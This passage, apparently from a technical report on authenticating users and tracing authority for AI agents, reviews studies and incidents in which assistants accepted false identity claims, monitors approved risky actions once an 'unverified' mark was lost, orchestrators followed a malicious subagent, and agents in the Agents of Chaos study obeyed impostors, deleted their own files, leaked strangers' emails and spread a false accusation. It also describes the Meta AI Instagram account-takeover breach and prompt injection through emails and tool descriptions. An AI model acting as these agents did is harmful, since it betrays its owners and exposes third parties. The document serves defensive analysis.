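A challenge can establish identity if nobody but the right person can answer it and the challenger can recognise a correct answer. The encrypted nonces in authentication protocols meet both conditions as long as the key stays secret. The memorable word a bank asks for meets them less securely, but the bank has it on file. The tests that Qwen and Mistral wrote met neither condition. Anyone who has read the documentation, or asked another model, can write a plausible answer about training methods. Mistral's test included a question about an undisclosed dataset, but Mistral had no record of the real one to check answers against. It could assess only whether they sounded like a developer's. Abbas and Xu point out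 that harder questions would not help, because nothing ties an answer to a person.

The researchers also asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict changed what the user could see or do. Both models reported no hidden mode, relaxed safety rules or extra tool permissions. Abbas and Xu conclude that falsely authenticating a user and granting extra privileges are separate failures. The distinction is sound, but these answers are weak evidence for it because the models were describing their own behaviour. In a more direct test, Llama accepted the user as its developer but still refused requests for server names, internal addresses and keys. However, the model was running on a researcher's own computer, so it probably had few secrets to reveal.

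The study is very small. Abbas and Xu report no repeated runs and don't name the versions of ChatGPT and Claude they used. None of the models used a tool to act on its verdict. The results show that this failure can occur, but not how often, or whether Claude would again refuse a differently worded request.

In an agent, the harm would probably come later, when software saves the verdict. If the assistant's memory records that a user is a verified developer, the assistant may treat that as fact in the next conversation. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but to prevent it they suggest storing each role with who vouched for it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires, in fields that generated text can't create or upgrade.

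### Losing the word "unverified"

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured a similar loss for claims of permission. Many agent systems include a *monitor*, a second model that approves or refuses each proposed action. The monitor often reads a summary instead of the original conversation, and a summary can keep the claim that an action is authorised but omit that nobody has checked the claim.

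Hu wrote 40 risky requests that would be reasonable with real permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard or issuing a $480 refund. The monitor saw each request under four conditions:

1. The note makes no claim about permission.
2. The note reports that a planning agent asserts the action is authorised, and marks this as unverified.
3. The note simply states that the action is authorised.
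4. The note states that the action is authorised, and marks this as verified.

Eleven models served as monitors. The table gives the approval rates for six of them.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark lost | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
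| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(For the open-weight models, the figures are the average probability that the model gave to approving. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, they are the share of sampled answers that approved.)

The first four monitors became much more cautious when they saw the mark. Once it was removed, they approved the requests about as often as if the permission had been verified. The last two ignored the mark. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the requests when the note made no claim of permission and 99.4% when it made a claim labelled as unverified.

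Comparing only the second and third conditions can overstate how persuasive a bare claim is. With no claim, Qwen2.5-14B already approved three quarters of the requests. A bare claim raised this by 22 percentage points, whereas the unverified mark lowered it by 66. Most of the jump from 8.9% to 97.5% therefore comes from removing a warning. With Llama-3.1-8B, the bare claim accounts for 36 points of the change and the mark for 19.

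The warning also affects legitimate work. Hu included 16 harmless requests, and keeping the mark lowered Llama-3.1-8B's approval of these from 70% to 40%.

The third note also differs from the second in omitting who made the claim. Hu therefore tried a note that named the requester as the source but didn't describe the claim as unverified. This tests whether a model separates what somebody asserts from what is true. Qwen2.5-14B mostly failed, approving 87% of the risky requests with this note and 16% when the note used the word "unverified". In BAN logic terms, it went from "the requester said this" to "this is so" without establishing that the requester was an authority on the matter.

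The same weakness appeared with requests that other researchers had written. Hu tested nine open-weight monitors on 754 harmful prompts from the WildGuard collection and 250 unsafe tool actions from the ATBench collection. In these tests, the version without a mark kept the claim's source, such as a supervisor, and left out only whether anyone had checked the claim.

| Condition | Average approval, WildGuard | Average approval, ATBench |
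|---|---|---|
| No claim | 15.6% | 53.0% |
| Marked unverified | 22.5% | 62.9% |
| Source named, mark lost | 29.8% | 73.5% |
| Marked verified | 36.5% | 76.4% |

Even a claim marked as unverified made these monitors more likely to approve something harmful. Verification should not have made much difference to the WildGuard prompts either, because a harmful request is still harmful when the person making it has permission.

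The mark can disappear without an attacker. Hu had five models write summaries and another five compress notes for an agent's memory. Two stronger models then judged whether the unverified status had survived. The summaries lost it in 10% to 13% of cases and the compressed notes in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. When Hu connected a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor, average approval of the risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81% across the three monitors tested. Rejections of harmless requests fell to zero, so a team that measured only how many legitimate requests got through would see the lossy chain as an improvement.

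A better summariser kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Its summaries often stated the permission in the main clause and put the caveat in a separate remark at the end.

Telling the monitor not to accept unverified claims of permission gave mixed results. Losing the mark no longer affected two of the Qwen models but affected a smaller Qwen model more than before, and Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many harmless requests even when their permission was verified.

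Hu's models are mostly small and all well behind the strongest current systems, so the percentages may not hold for those systems. A more capable monitor might refuse any bare claim of permission, but it still could not tell a checked claim from an unchecked one if the summary made them look identical. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data that the monitor reads directly, but did not build such a system.

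### Trusting an agent by its label

When an agent gives work to other agents, it may know them only as entries in a list. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such an entry affects what happens next. In its benchmark, TrustFork, an *orchestrator* model divides a task among four subagents. Three work for the user, and the fourth has a private goal, such as carrying out an instruction hidden in a web page, that makes its advice dangerous. The list may show which model each subagent runs on, whether that model is expensive or cheap, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers can falsify any of these labels.

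The orchestrator obtained the dangerous subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed, so that outsiders appeared as relatives and vice versa. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on the system's final action. The dangerous response determined the outcome in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. The labels may not account for all of either difference, because the mix of models behind them also changes in the examples that Mao and colleagues show side by side.

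Other subagents often contradicted the dangerous response too late or with too little effect. Across 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software, the orchestrator still acted on the response in an average of 72% of the cases in which another subagent contradicted it. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48.6% of these cases when running under OpenCode. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction led the orchestrator to change course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when the correction came after that action.

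Mao and colleagues tested two remedies, hiding the labels and attesting them (proving to the orchestrator that they are genuine), with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator in three agent programs. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores but slightly increased the score for harm in the final state in two of the three programs. Attesting the labels increased that harm score in all three, so neither remedy reliably prevented harm. The increase from attesting was large in OpenCode, from 17.6 to 24.1, but small in OpenClaw, from 16.7 to 16.9.

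Proof of identity can make matters worse. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation makes a label more credible without removing its influence. The orchestrator correctly learns which model sent a message, then treats that as a reason to follow that model's advice. This confuses authentication with authorization, just as paying Ben because the message really came from him would.

### Owners, impostors and strangers

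These experiments used prepared tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead ran agents that people could approach as they liked, and twenty AI researchers tried to break them over two weeks in early 2026. The agents had memory and email accounts, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Their owners and everyone else talked to them mainly on Discord, a chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers looked for failures that could happen and did not try to measure how often they would.

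One researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and told the researcher that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID didn't match the name and refused again.

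The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier exchange from there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner based on the name and tone. It followed instructions to delete the files containing its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. Several people had previously tried to impersonate an owner and failed.

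Ash's successful check had depended on the history of that one channel. It could compare the new "Chris" with somebody it had just refused, but in a fresh channel there was nobody to compare him with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would give it something to compare in every channel. They note that this depends on Discord and would be harder for an agent that works across many services. (The next section covers ways for software to carry proof of identity from one request to another.)

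After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to get Ash to spread a false accusation about a named man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others, and only an unrelated suspension stopped it from also posting it on a social network for agents.

Agents often complied with strangers who weren't pretending to be someone else. A researcher who did not own Doug or Mira asked them to run commands, create and transfer files, and show what files contained, and they did most of it. Another researcher told Ash that he was short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones. Jarvis refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so with the number included.

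The agents correctly identified their owners, so better authentication would not have prevented most of this. But they lacked, or did not apply, a rule about what other people could have them do, and tended to decide based on whether a request looked harmful. A list of email subjects looks harmless, though the owner might well mind a stranger having it.

An agent could also treat a person's grievance as permission to direct it. Ash, Chris's agent, had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them complained. His complaint was fair, but it gave him no authority over Ash. He rejected each remedy that Ash offered and demanded a larger one, until Ash had removed the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. Ash stayed only because Chris told it to.

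In another case, a stranger gained lasting influence through Ash's memory. He proposed that they write rules for the Discord server together in an online document he could edit, and Ash saved a link to it. The stranger later added a list of banned members to the document, and when he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. Nobody had verified that he was allowed to make rules for Chris's agent, and Ash had saved the link without noting this.

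The agents also resisted many attempts at manipulation. One researcher tried more than a dozen variations of false administrator tags on one agent, along with invented configuration commands and instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image. The agent refused all of them and described the tags as words in angle brackets. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even as a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in its owner's stored mail, although it was technically able to and had already shown the mail to the person asking.

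Two agents running on the same model can respond differently to the same request. When a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Mira agreed and Doug refused. They later read each other's summaries in a shared channel. Doug warned there that the request fitted a pattern of attempts to explore their systems, and they settled on a more cautious policy. The correction was useful but came too late to stop Mira from moving the file.

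In the most revealing of the failed attacks, a researcher emailed claiming to be Andy, the owner of Doug and Mira. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts, and asked both agents to stop listening to the false Andy. Both refused, but Shapira and colleagues describe their resistance as shallow. The agents had messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was really Andy, and received a reply saying yes. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents then treated their agreement with each other as further support, though both were relying on that one account.

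The researcher offered other evidence, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug replied that accepting it would mean "letting you define what counts as proof." This was a better answer than Qwen and Mistral gave when they wrote their own tests, but it would also have prevented a real owner who had lost his accounts from regaining control of his agents. Online services deal with such owners every day, and in 2026 Meta gave a chatbot part of the job of helping them.

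### The Instagram account-recovery breach

In March 2026, Meta announced that an AI assistant would provide support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including password resets. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that hackers had used the assistant to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions were spreading on Telegram by 31 May. The hackers asked the assistant to link someone else's account to their own email address, then used a code sent to that address to reset the password.

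Meta reported the breach to American state authorities. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), it began on 17 April, Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people.

That total is an upper bound. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, explains how Meta counted the 37 users in that state. Meta included anyone whose password the tool had reset, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. The real owners may have made some of these resets. SecurityWeek applies the same reasoning to the national total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gives the total as "at least 20,225", which presents the upper bound as a lower bound.

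In the Nebraska letter, Meta states that the support tool "functioned as intended". It blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check whether the email address a person supplied matched the one on record for the account. The system should have rejected the request when the addresses differed, but it sent the reset link to the supplied address anyway. By Meta's explanation, the assistant passed on a request and other software wrongly approved it.

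Press reports put more of the blame on the chatbot. Krebs on Security describes hackers tricking it, and *this week in security* reports that they did so repeatedly. Krebs on Security also quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, who compares the chatbot with human support staff and sees both as eager to help and open to persuasion.

The published evidence shows little persuasion. In the video that 404 Media describes, the hacker makes a short, polite request and gives no argument for it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. He faulted Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that let it hand over an account in one step.

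Still, Meta's claim that the tool functioned as intended is generous to Meta. A recovery tool is supposed to return accounts to their owners, but this one gave them to strangers. The claim holds only if "the tool" means the part that holds the conversation, and a different component was responsible for checking ownership. The letter doesn't explain what the assistant itself was supposed to check, so it is unclear whether the model had any reason to refuse.

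If Meta's account is right, a more sceptical model would have been at best a secondary safeguard, because anyone who reached the faulty code another way, perhaps through an ordinary web form, could also have exploited it. The software that issues the reset link should compare the address with the account's records before any reset can start, and Meta promised to add this check before relaunching the tool.

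Even if the hackers did persuade the chatbot, the check should sit outside the model, so that a persuaded model could ask for the reset but not complete it. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that an attacker controls the conversation. A separate policy layer should establish who is behind the session before anything runs. Training the model to be more suspicious might reduce the number of bad requests, but without a separate check, nothing would stop the ones it still made.

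The two explanations differ more over how much else needs repair. If the cause was a bug in one piece of code, Meta needs to fix it and look for similar bugs, and it has announced a review of similar recovery processes on its other platforms. If the assistant was deciding whom to believe, Meta also needs to examine everything else the assistant can do, because each action may depend on the same judgement. Either way, the breach fits the confused deputy pattern, because Meta's software used its authority over every account on behalf of people who had no such authority.

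Two-factor authentication protected accounts because it checked identity independently of anything the hacker had told the assistant. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it. Meta likewise wrote in its letter that an intruder who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

Meta says it disabled the tool the day it identified the attacks. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hackers were still taking over accounts a day after Meta declared the problem resolved. These later takeovers could have come from resets the hackers had already completed, but neither Meta's letter nor the press coverage establishes whether they did.

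The missing check would have worked because a link sent to the registered address reaches only someone who can read that mailbox. It would also turn away a genuine owner who has lost both the mailbox and the password. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security suggested that Meta had built the assistant partly to relink lost addresses. Such an owner is in the position Andy would have been in if the email to Doug and Mira had been true, and a hacker could type the same things into the chat.

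## Binding each request to one authenticated session

As long as Ana can still log in to her bank, she has to prove who she is only once. The bank then has to recognise each later request as part of the session she opened.

HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to communicate, treats every request as independent. To link requests, websites use a *cookie*, a short piece of text that the server sends after login and the browser returns with every later request to the same site. When the bank receives a request with the cookie it gave Ana, it treats the request as hers.

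A session cookie is a *bearer token*, a credential that works for whoever holds it. Unlike the secret key in an authentication protocol, which stays with its owner, a cookie travels with every request. Two-factor authentication, which protected accounts in the Instagram breach, doesn't stop a thief who has Ana's cookie, because the server issued it after she had supplied both factors.

Malware on a victim's computer can steal cookies by reading them from the browser's files and memory, or by waiting for the victim to log in somewhere new, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026). It sends the cookies to the attacker's server, and attackers often trade or sell the access. Because this malware can read whatever the browser can, Ackerman and colleagues see no reliable way for software alone to stop the copying. Sites have mostly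 tried to detect stolen sessions afterwards from unusual behaviour.

### Forged requests, forged logins and fixed sessions

Some attacks work even if the attacker never sees the cookie, because the browser attaches it to requests automatically. In *cross-site request forgery*, Ana is logged in to her bank and opens a page on another site. That page makes her browser send the bank a payment request with the bank's cookie attached. The bank can tell that the request came from Ana's browser, but it wrongly concludes that Ana made it. The browser is a confused deputy because it uses Ana's authority to carry out the request of a page that has no authority over her account.

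The bank's standard defence is to put an unpredictable value in its payment form, tie that value to Ana's session, and refuse any payment request without it. Browsers stop one site from reading another site's pages, so the hostile page can send a request but can't include the value. The bank can also set its cookie's *SameSite* attribute, which makes the browser leave the cookie out of most requests that other sites start.

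In *login forgery*, the hostile page makes Ana's browser log in to a site with the attacker's name and password. The site correctly identifies the account as the attacker's, but Ana thinks it is her own. If she saves a payment card or uploads a document, the attacker can log in later and find it. An unpredictable value in the login form prevents this too, but developers can easily forget to add one because there seems to be no session to protect before login.

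An assistant can make the same mistake as Ana if its connection to her file storage belongs to an attacker's account. It will save her documents there, and the attacker can choose what it reads back. OAuth protects against this with a random value called *state*. The client creates the value before it sends the browser to log in, and checks that the same value comes back. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that connect agents to online tools and found that the state value was missing, fixed or predictable in three of them. An attacker can use this flaw to get a client to tie the victim's session to an authorization code of the attacker's choosing.

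In *session fixation*, the attacker gets Ana's browser to use a session identifier that the attacker already knows, then waits for her to log in. If the site keeps the same identifier after login, the attacker holds the identifier of an authenticated session, and the site accepts the attacker's requests as Ana's. Sites prevent this by issuing a new identifier at login and refusing any that they didn't create.

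### Proof of possession

None of these defences helps once a thief has copied the cookie itself. To make a copied cookie useless without a secret key, the server needs *proof of possession*, in which the client shows that it controls the key without revealing it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, standardised a method called Token Binding in 2018. The browser signed a value derived from its current encrypted connection, and the site could tie its cookies to the signing key, so a cookie copied to another computer would fail. The proof depended on details of the encrypted connection, so the browser, the site's encryption software and any equipment that handled encryption for the site all had to support it. Few sites supported Token Binding, and Chrome's developers dropped it the same year, judging that so little use didn't justify the work of maintaining it and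 the risk of breaking sites.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, put the proof in the web request instead, where an application can create and check it without changing the connection. Their standard is also known as RFC 9449. The client makes a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. With every request, the client sends the token and a freshly signed proof. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, explains most of the checks that the receiving server makes:

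| Field in the proof | Content | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The client's public key, which must match the fingerprint in the token | Using a stolen token with a different key |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Using the proof with a different token |
| `htm` | The type of request, such as POST | Using the proof for another type of request |
| `htu` | The address of the request | Sending the proof to a different address |
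| `iat` | The time of creation | Using the proof much later |
| `jti` | An identifier unique to this proof | Using the proof twice |
| `nonce` (if the server requires one) | A value that the server supplied | Preparing proofs in advance for later use |

The last three fields provide the timestamp, the record of accepted messages and the challenge used in older authentication protocols, and they have the same drawbacks. The documentation for oid4pay, a payment protocol for agents, gives typical settings. The server accepts a proof whose time is within 60 seconds of its own clock, and remembers each identifier for 60 seconds. If the agent's first request has no fresh nonce, the server rejects the request and sends a nonce, and the agent has to try again.

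No field in a DPoP proof covers the body of the request. If the bank takes all payment orders at a single address, nothing in the proof would distinguish an order for €400 from one for €4,000. Encryption normally protects the amount on its way to the bank, but a compromised intermediary could change it after decryption and the proof would still pass. DPoP therefore establishes less than Ana's signature on the order itself, which would cover the amount.

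DPoP also can't protect a key that a thief can copy. If the client keeps its key in an ordinary file next to the token, malware can take both.

### Device-bound sessions in Chrome

Device Bound Session Credentials, or DBSC, deal with this by keeping the key in hardware. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft from the consortium that develops web standards, defines the method for browsers. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, explains how a site uses it:

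1. When Ana logs in, the site's response includes a header that starts the registration of a key.
2. The browser creates a key pair. On Windows, Chrome protects the secret key with the computer's Trusted Platform Module, a security component that can sign with a key without exporting it.
3. The browser sends the public key to a registration address on the site. The site stores the key and returns the settings for the session.
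4. The browser uses a short-lived cookie in the normal way.
5. When the cookie expires, the browser contacts a refresh address. The site sends a challenge, and if the browser's answer shows that it still has the key, the site issues a new cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it. The cookie is still a bearer token, so a shorter lifetime gives more protection. But a very short lifetime requires frequent refreshes, and each one can delay a request while the security hardware signs.

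The design avoids Token Binding's problem because a site only has to add the registration and refresh addresses, and the rest of its software goes on reading cookies as before. W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, would have preferred a lower-level design in which the server starts each refresh. In *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), a member of that group predicted that fitting the design to current partners would make it easier to adopt but harder to adapt later. Chrome's developers replied that one login system may serve many applications with different owners, who couldn't all rewrite their software. Token Binding's history supports the developers on this point, since a more flexible design is of little use if sites don't adopt it.

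Google released DBSC for Chrome on Windows in 2026. Rubery says the release was in Chrome 145, but in their 9 April announcement, he, Ackerman and Ehinger say it was in Chrome 146 and that a macOS version will follow. When Chrome's developers decided in February to release DBSC, the makers of Firefox and Safari had not taken a public position on it.

The evidence that DBSC works is encouraging but limited. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions protected by an early version, which Google had used for about a year, but they give no figure and describe no comparison group. Thieves may have switched to unprotected sessions, which wouldn't show up in a count of thefts from protected ones.

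DBSC could also affect agents that use a user's browser session. An assistant that controls the browser on Ana's computer would keep working, because the browser can reach the key. A cloud-hosted assistant that works from a copy of her cookies would lose access when the bound cookie expired, just as a thief would. That assistant would need its own login or token, which would let the bank tell it apart from Ana.

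### Sessions in the Model Context Protocol

Agents often reach online services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. It lets a language-model application find and call tools such as a calendar, a database or a payment service. The program that offers the tools, called an MCP server, can run on Ana's computer or on the internet, where it has the same problem as her bank's website.

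MCP first appeared without required authentication for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues report that the March 2025 version adopted OAuth with PKCE, a safeguard that applies proof of possession to a single login. The client generates a secret and sends only its hash when it requests authorization. It must then present the secret itself to exchange the resulting code for a token, so a thief who has only the code can't use it. Of the 119 servers Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 either accepted logins without PKCE or allowed a weaker variant that doesn't hash the secret. Six servers accepted the same code twice.

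The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance requires standard web defences against request forgery on pages where a user approves access. An MCP server that sends users to another company's login must create a random state value for each attempt, accept it only once and let it expire soon, for example after ten minutes. Cookies that record the user's approval need the SameSite attribute. The protocol has been slower to adopt proof of possession for access tokens, and the list of changes for its 28 July 2026 version contains no such requirement.

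Besides the login, versions up to 25 November 2025 had sessions of their own. The July 2026 version removed them and made the protocol *stateless*, meaning that each request contains everything the server needs to interpret it. The Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the release candidate compares the two designs:

| | Up to 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The client and server exchange opening messages | The client can call a tool immediately |
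| Link between requests | A session identifier in a request header | None in the protocol, though a server can issue its own identifiers |
| Which copy of the server can answer | The one that opened the session, unless all copies share a store of sessions | Any copy |
| How the server asks the user a question | Over a connection that stays open | By returning the question, which the client answers when it repeats the request |

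The project removed sessions mainly so that a company running many copies of a server would no longer have to send each client back to the same copy. Removing them also made some functions harder to provide safely. For example, the project dropped a command that listed running tasks because, without sessions, it had no safe way to limit the list to the right client.

In the new version, clients should state their name and version number with every request. This helps with finding faults, but it doesn't establish who sent the request, because any program can send any name.

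In the project's example of the new way of asking questions, a tool stops to ask whether it should delete three files. The client then resends the original request with the user's answer and a record of the server's progress. If Ana's assistant used this method to confirm the €900 for flights, her "yes, go ahead" in the group chat would be sent with the request it answered. The server can ask a question only while it is working on a request from that client. The application must still show Ana the right question and collect the answer from her, and the protocol can't check that it has. The server should also be able to detect changes to the returned record, because the client could have altered it.

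### State handles

Many tools still have to keep information between requests, such as which basket a shopper is filling. Under the new design, the server creates a *state handle*, such as a basket number, and returns it to the model in a tool's result. The model includes the handle in later calls as an ordinary argument.

The project's announcement presents this as an improvement because the model can reason about handles and combine them across tools. But the change also puts handles in the text the model reads and writes. The old session identifier was in a request header, which the connecting software could process without showing it to the model. A handle in the model's input may end up in a log, a summary or a message to another agent, so the server can't assume it will stay secret.

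In *state handle hijacking*, an attacker obtains or guesses another user's handle and uses it in their own call. If the server doesn't check whose handle it is, the attacker can read or change that user's data. The current guidance therefore says that a server must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends handles that expire and are hard to guess.

To enforce the rule, the guidance recommends storing each piece of state under both the user's identity and the handle. The server takes the identity from the verified access token and ignores any name in the request. If Ana's basket has the handle 4711, the server stores it under "Ana, 4711". If Ben sends the same handle, the server looks for "Ben, 4711" and finds nothing. The check works the same way for every request, unlike the Discord agent's check of its owner, which failed when the impostor opened a new channel.

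The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* for the November 2025 version gave almost the same advice for session identifiers. It forbade servers to use sessions for authentication and recommended storing session data under the user's identity. The rule therefore predates the move to a stateless protocol, and it still applies. In the older design, an attacker with a stolen session identifier could place a message in a queue shared by several copies of a server, and the server would deliver it to the genuine client as its own. The new version removes this route for attack by dropping the resumable connections that could carry such messages.

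Keying state by user works only if the server knows who the user is. If a server requires no login, only the handle separates one person's data from another's, so the handle becomes a bearer token regardless of the guidance.

A flaw in oatpp-mcp, a C++ implementation of MCP, made its session identifiers predictable. According to *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025), a notice from the security company JFrog, the software used the memory address of each session's data as the session identifier. Addresses are not random, and a program reuses them when earlier data is gone. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could therefore guess identifiers that the server would later give to other clients, take over their sessions and make the server return malicious responses. As in session fixation, the attacker knows the identifier before the victim starts using it.

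JFrog rated the flaw, CVE-2025-6515, as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10. The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, listed no exploitation on the day JFrog announced the flaw. The server may treat the attacker as the client, and the client's model may also treat the attacker's text as a tool's output.

Random identifiers would have prevented the guessing, but they don't help if an identifier leaks. PolicyLayer's *Session hijacking in HTTP MCP* describes a 2026 flaw in the MCP software kit for Ruby, which didn't tie session identifiers to the authenticated client. Anyone who found a valid identifier in a log could connect to that session and read its data. Storing the session under the verified user's identity would have prevented this.

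Zhou and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues on MCP servers that save the result of one authorization and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them. Such a server authenticates Ana properly and then treats the next caller as Ana, so that caller doesn't have to steal or guess anything.

Many servers may need the advice on session identifiers long after the protocol has dropped them, because they are slow to adopt new versions. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found that on 28 April 2026, 89.4% of reachable services reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, and only 0.7% reported the November 2025 version, then the latest.

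### Servers that don't authenticate anyone

In the most recent count, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported on 2 December that 53% of 8,774 remote MCP servers had no authentication. Earlier counts vary widely. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) describes an early scan by the security company Knostic, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports four scans from July 2026. Much of the variation comes from which servers each study counted.

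| Study | Servers | Without authentication | Source of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 | 100% | A hand-checked sample of 1,862 found by an internet scan |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | 41% | Two search engines for internet-connected devices |
| Padilla, 21 July 2026 | 464 | 23% | Eleven sources, including registries, code sites and internet scans |
| Aleinikov, December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% | Data from AllMCPs |

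Two of these studies are also the source of more alarming figures. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, reports that Knostic scanned about 2,000 servers and found that every one lacked authentication, but Knostic had checked only 119. Padilla's headline figure is that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested in depth lacked OAuth, but some of those used fixed tokens or keys instead. He also left out any server that answered his opening message with an authentication error, so his sample is missing many well-protected servers. The 23% in the table, which counts servers that let anyone call their tools, is a better measure of openness, though it is probably also too high because of the same exclusion.

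*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (September 2026) drew 179 addresses from two public registries and found that 94.6% of the servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth, which the platform handles before a request reaches the server. Internet scans, by contrast, pick up many servers that people run themselves, where the developer has to add login.

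Leaving a server open is sometimes reasonable. A weather service has little reason to know who is asking, and Zhou and colleagues found that most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys also found roughly 90 reachable servers with tools whose names suggested they could run commands on the machine, though it didn't try them, and some may have been decoys.

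The risk is greatest when an open server has its own credentials. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no login but use a stored password or token to reach the system behind them. Every caller then acts with the server's authority, as Tymshare's customers acted with the compiler's authority.

Authentication also doesn't guarantee that a server can tell its users apart. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of servers relied on fixed tokens or keys, which people often use in single-user setups. If a team shares a key, the server can identify the team behind a request but not the member who sent it, so it can't store state separately for each member.

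### Compromised devices and hostile text

Malware on Ana's computer can defeat device-bound sessions without stealing the key. According to W3C's draft, any program running as the user will probably be able to sign with the key. The malware has to act from her computer, where security software has a better chance of noticing it, and it loses access when someone removes it. Until then, the bank can't distinguish its requests from Ana's.

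Malware already present when Ana logs in can do lasting harm by registering a key that the attacker controls. Logging in through another site creates a similar risk. Many identity providers don't ask for a password if the user is already logged in, so malware that is only briefly on Ana's computer could open a session at a second site with its own key, and then take that key elsewhere. The draft proposes that the second site accept only the key that Ana's browser registered with the identity provider, assuming she registered it before the infection.

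This limit matters more with agents because they give people reasons to install more programs. A local MCP server usually runs with the same rights as the user, so a malicious one can do much the same things as other malware on the computer.

Hostile text can do harm even when it arrives through a secure session. Ana's assistant can fetch her mail over an encrypted connection, with a valid token, from the right mail server, and still receive a hostile email signed "Ana". The session shows that the mail server delivered the email, but not that anyone with authority over the assistant wrote it.

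The server itself may also supply the hostile text. Padilla points out that agents treat tool descriptions as trusted context when they decide which tools to call. His tests flagged 47 of 414 servers for problems such as instructions hidden in a tool's description or tools that changed after the first connection. If Ana's assistant connects to such a server, authentication confirms only that the assistant has reached the intended server.

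An assistant that follows the email's instructions resembles the browser in cross-site request forgery. Each uses Ana's credentials for a request that somebody else started. The web's defence works because the hostile page can't read the secret value in the bank's form. It doesn't work against the email, because the assistant can read the email and also has everything needed for a valid request. The assistant signs the proof with the right key and sends Ana's own handle, so the bank receives an order for €2,000 that passes every check on her session.

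## Tracing authority from a person to an action

Ana's bank can establish that the €2,000 order came from her assistant, over her session, this morning. It still has to find out whether anyone entitled to spend Ana's money authorized the assistant to make such a payment. If the order also passed through the travel company's agent, the bank has to account for that agent too.

### The "speaks for" relation

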